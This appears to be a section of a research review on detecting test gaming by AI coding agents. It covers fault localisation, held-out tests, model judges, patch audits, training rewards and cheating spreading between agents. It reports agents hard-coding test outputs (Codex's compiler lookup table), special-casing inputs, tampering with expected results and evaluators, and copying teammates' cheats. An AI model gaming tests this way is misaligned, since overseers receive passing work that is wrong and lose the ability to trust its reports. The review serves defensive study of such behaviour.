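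Tests often don't run the code that agents change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) studied 4,882 pull requests from five agents and found that in 64.8 per cent of those for Python projects, no existing test ran any changed line. Code that no test runs is therefore poor evidence that an agent gamed the tests. The evidence is stronger when a test supplies an input that should trigger the code and the code still doesn't run.

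If an agent has altered the tests, some may no longer run, or their expected results may have changed. A reviewer can compare the tests that ran before and after the patch, then run the original tests on the patched program. If the agent had changed the "-1" test to expect −1, the original version of that test would fail.

Many changes to tests are legitimate. If the issue had asked for a default port of 8080 instead of 80, the empty-string test would have to change. Some tests also include a check that skips them on unsupported operating systems. Hora and Robbes found that 23 per cent of agents' commits added or modified test files, compared with 13 per cent of other commits, so changed tests are routine in agents' work. Deleting tests can also be harmless. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script in 3.4 per cent of its runs on EvilGenie's clearly specified problems, but only after its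 solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues think it learned to tidy up during training.

If a patch interferes with the test runner, two records of the same run may disagree. For example, the test report may list four passing tests when a separate trace contains only three. The mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a runner that reuses saved results or a recorder that missed a second process. Evidence is not independent if it is recorded where the patch can alter it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) similarly concludes from research on model-written tests that they are most useful when something outside the model measures or filters them.

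### Why SBFL points away from the special case

Suppose a reviewer suspects Patch B and adds a fifth test, which requires "-2" to raise a ValueError. The test fails, so SBFL now has a failing run to work with:

| Line | "" | "8080" | "70000" | "-1" | "-2" | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ran | ran | ran | ran | ran | 0.447 |
| 3 `return 80` | ran | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 3a `if s == "-1":` | – | ran | ran | ran | ran | 0.500 |
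| 3b `raise ValueError(s)` | – | – | – | ran | – | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | – | ran | ran | – | ran | 0.577 |
| 6 `raise ValueError(s)` | – | – | ran | – | – | 0 |
| 7 `return n` | – | ran | – | – | ran | 0.707 |
| Result | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | |

These scores match those in the port monitor example, where the run on "-2" was also the only failure. Line 7 ranks first, and line 3b, which contains the special case, scores zero because no failing run reaches it.

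Special cases like this one score zero because the inputs they recognise get the expected result, so the runs that enter them pass. Other inputs may fail, but they never enter the special case. SBFL is designed to find code that causes failures by running, whereas line 3b is at fault because it doesn't run often enough. The failing test does run the condition on line 3a, but so do three passing tests, which lowers its score. Comparing Patch B with the old program doesn't single out the patch either, because it diverges from that program on fewer inputs than the correct patch does.

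The ranking is still useful for repairing the bug. A check for negative numbers just before line 7 would make all five tests pass and also handle every other negative port. Lines 3a and 3b would then be redundant, which a reviewer could confirm by deleting them and rerunning the tests. But an agent could instead extend line 3a to recognise "-2". All five tests would then pass too, and there would be no ranking because it requires a failing test.

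SBFL copes better with hollow implementations, because a test that exposes an empty function usually has to call it.

### Held-out tests and model judges

What a held-out test reveals depends on how it differs from the visible tests. Patch B would pass a held-out test on "70001" but fail one on "-2".

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, designed held-out tests to differ from the visible ones in a particular way. Their 30 tasks require an agent to build a whole program, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The written specification covers both kinds of test. Zhao and colleagues then measure the gap

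Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test the share of held-out tests.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but the gap varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points (28 in the abstract) with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000.

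In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex was asked to build a C compiler and submitted a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their outputs. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. A call trace would have shown that it never analysed a program. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent selected the table because it compared candidates by their scores on the visible tests.

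Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't use columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues don't think this was deliberate, yet they call the whole difference between visible and held-out pass rates a "reward hacking gap". Much of it is probably unintentional overfitting, or the greater difficulty of combining features. When they made tests that combined features visible, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

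Held-out tests were much less useful in EvilGenie, which gives agents 154 difficult programming contest problems. Gabor and colleagues withheld a random 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven gamed the tests, and three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcut solutions passed both sets of tests.

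A language model that read the problem and the solution did better. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of gaming. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the whole dataset contained only 12 known cases and people reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged. On the other nine problems, the tests contained errors or rejected valid answers. Each agent hard-coded answers for two to four of these problems, and the judges made more mistakes on them, though many of those cases were debatable.

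The two benchmarks reach different conclusions about held-out tests largely because their held-out tests differ. EvilGenie's are a random sample of the same suite as the visible tests, so a shortcut that passes the visible tests often passes them too, whereas SpecBench's check something the visible tests leave out. The programs differ as well. A contest solution is usually a single short file in which a list of hard-coded answers stands out, while a fault in a large database may lie in how thousands of lines of code work together. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger programs and cite a study in which they did. SpecBench didn't compare its held-out tests with a judge, so it is unclear which would work better on large programs.

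Deshpande and colleagues' results also suggest caution about judges. They had a model generate 517 logs of coding sessions, about half of which contained gaming, and had software engineers check them. GPT-5.2, the best judge they tried, reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 63 per cent when it compared several logs side by side and 45 per cent when it saw one at a time. Judges were worse at detecting gaming that depended on the code's purpose than gaming visible in its form. GPT-5.2 is now old, and the gaming in the logs was designed to be subtle.

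### Auditing patches that have passed

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes new tests for each passing patch. A language model turns the task description into a checklist and uses branch coverage to find parts of the patch that no official test runs. It also looks for hard-coded values and special-cased inputs. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail with the agent's patch and pass with the reference patch. A second model then checks whether the task description requires the tested behaviour.

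TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4 per cent) from leading models on five benchmarks. The rate was 7.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 53.6 per cent on SWE-Marathon, though the second figure covers only 28 patches for two tasks. The TestJack report mostly discusses requirements that the official tests left unchecked, so these rates measure how often patches were wrong, not how often models gamed the tests.

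One rejected patch comes from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task was to move readers' notes from one book record to another, keep any notes that conflicted with existing ones, and report the number of conflicts. The official test contains exactly one conflict. The agent's patch returns 1 however many conflicts there are, and it abandons the whole move, including notes that could have moved safely. Running the patch with two conflicts exposes the fault, just as "-2" does for Patch B.

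The benchmark restores the official test file after applying an agent's patch, which undoes any changes to that file but doesn't guard against a constant in the program itself. Still, Yao and colleagues make no claim about the agent's intent, because the task description includes the phrase "one failure" and an instruction to leave the notes unchanged in a conflict. An honest reader could have understood that as a request to cancel the whole move.

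In another case, an agent had to store the locations of album artwork in a music server's database. Its patch found the image files but didn't create the database column for their locations. The benchmark graded the patch with a single test, which checked only the search for files and ran 6.7 per cent of the lines the patch added. Tests already in the repository would have caught the mistake, but the benchmark didn't run them.

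TestJack rejected 43.5 per cent of the passing patches for DeepSWE, a benchmark whose tasks and tests people wrote from scratch. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports a far lower rate on a slightly later version. Of 1,344 passing patches by five leading models, 542 behaved differently from the reference patch on something the instructions mentioned, but only 12 (0.9 per cent of the 1,344) counted as wrong after two rounds of review by language models. Rajan calls this a lower bound and notes that the two audits covered different models and patches. Even so, the gap between the figures shows that the measured rate depends heavily on how an audit decides what a task required.

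#### Checking the new tests

A test meant to catch Patch B must fail on Patch B and pass on Patch C. A test that requires "-2" to raise a ValueError meets both conditions. A test that requires "-2" to raise a TypeError fails on both patches, and a second test on "-1" passes on both.

Rajan found that language models often write useless tests. He first had a model write wrong patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified tasks, then had Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, write tests to catch them. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the correct patch, 65 (61.9 per cent) failed on it. Some of these imported code from the wrong place or asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour.

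A model judge didn't reliably identify which tests blocked wrong patches. Across four versions of the procedure, it gave 92 verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch. Running the tests could settle 61 of these verdicts, and 31 were right, a precision of 0.51. Of the 30 wrong verdicts, 14 involved tests that failed on the correct patch, and 16 involved tests that passed on both patches. In one version, the judge classed seven of eight weak tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one.

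Eight tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the remedy doesn't depend on the rate. Anyone who has a correct patch and a wrong one can run each new test on both to check that the correct patch passes and the wrong one fails. In a later audit, Rajan obtained tests that met this standard for 290 of 324 patches that models had judged wrong. Without a correct version, a new test has to be justified by the request itself.

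Rajan also tested SWE-bench Pro V2, the repaired benchmark that Dan and colleagues released. Claude Sonnet 5.5, told to write wrong patches that would pass the tests, succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was supposed to reject untrusted arguments but rejected only the two in the tests. These results show that the tests can accept wrong patches, but they don't measure how often agents write such patches unprompted.

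### How gaming gets rewarded

If a gamed patch passes the tests during training, the model learns from it as a success. Rajan audited patches that developers had used to train a coding model, each chosen because it passed its tests. Of the 873 that could be compared with a reference fix, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from it on a case described in the issue, and a model reviewer judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong. A second model agreed about most of these but judged another 32 to be wrong. Some were clear special-casing, such as a patch that skipped the exact item the test checked. Many of the other differences were harmless, and in 15 cases the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

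The Qwen Team looked for gaming in the agent's log instead. In its training runs, the agent fitted its patch to the visible tests in 30 per cent of attempts, tampered with the tests' expected results in 3.69 per cent, and tampered with the evaluation system in 8.25 per cent. All three kinds of attempt passed less often than average, perhaps because agents resort to this when they are stuck. Attempts in which the agent had looked up an existing solution passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent overall.

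The team then penalised suspicious behaviour during training and updated its list of suspicious patterns as new ones appeared. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed with the help of such behaviour fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share that passed without it rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The team used the same kind of monitor to assign the penalties and measure the result, so the model may partly have learned to avoid the behaviour that the monitor recognises.

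Agents may also pick up gaming the tests from each other's work, without any training. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. A comparable test would require parse_port("8080") to return 8081. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Passing the faulty test was therefore strong evidence of cheating, although Vaid counted a general formula that happened to fit all the visible tests as honest.

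When working alone, 7 per cent of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In a later experiment, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 in a team condition without that sentence. Once agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

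Rejecting the cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. A model reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, as none of 3,055 agents in the same networks cheated on a second one.

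Vaid says cheating could spread through shared records such as a code repository, so merging Patch B might also encourage later agents to write similar patches. The experiments used small problems with a deliberately faulty test and don't show how often this happens in real projects. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but did not check whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops other agents from copying it.
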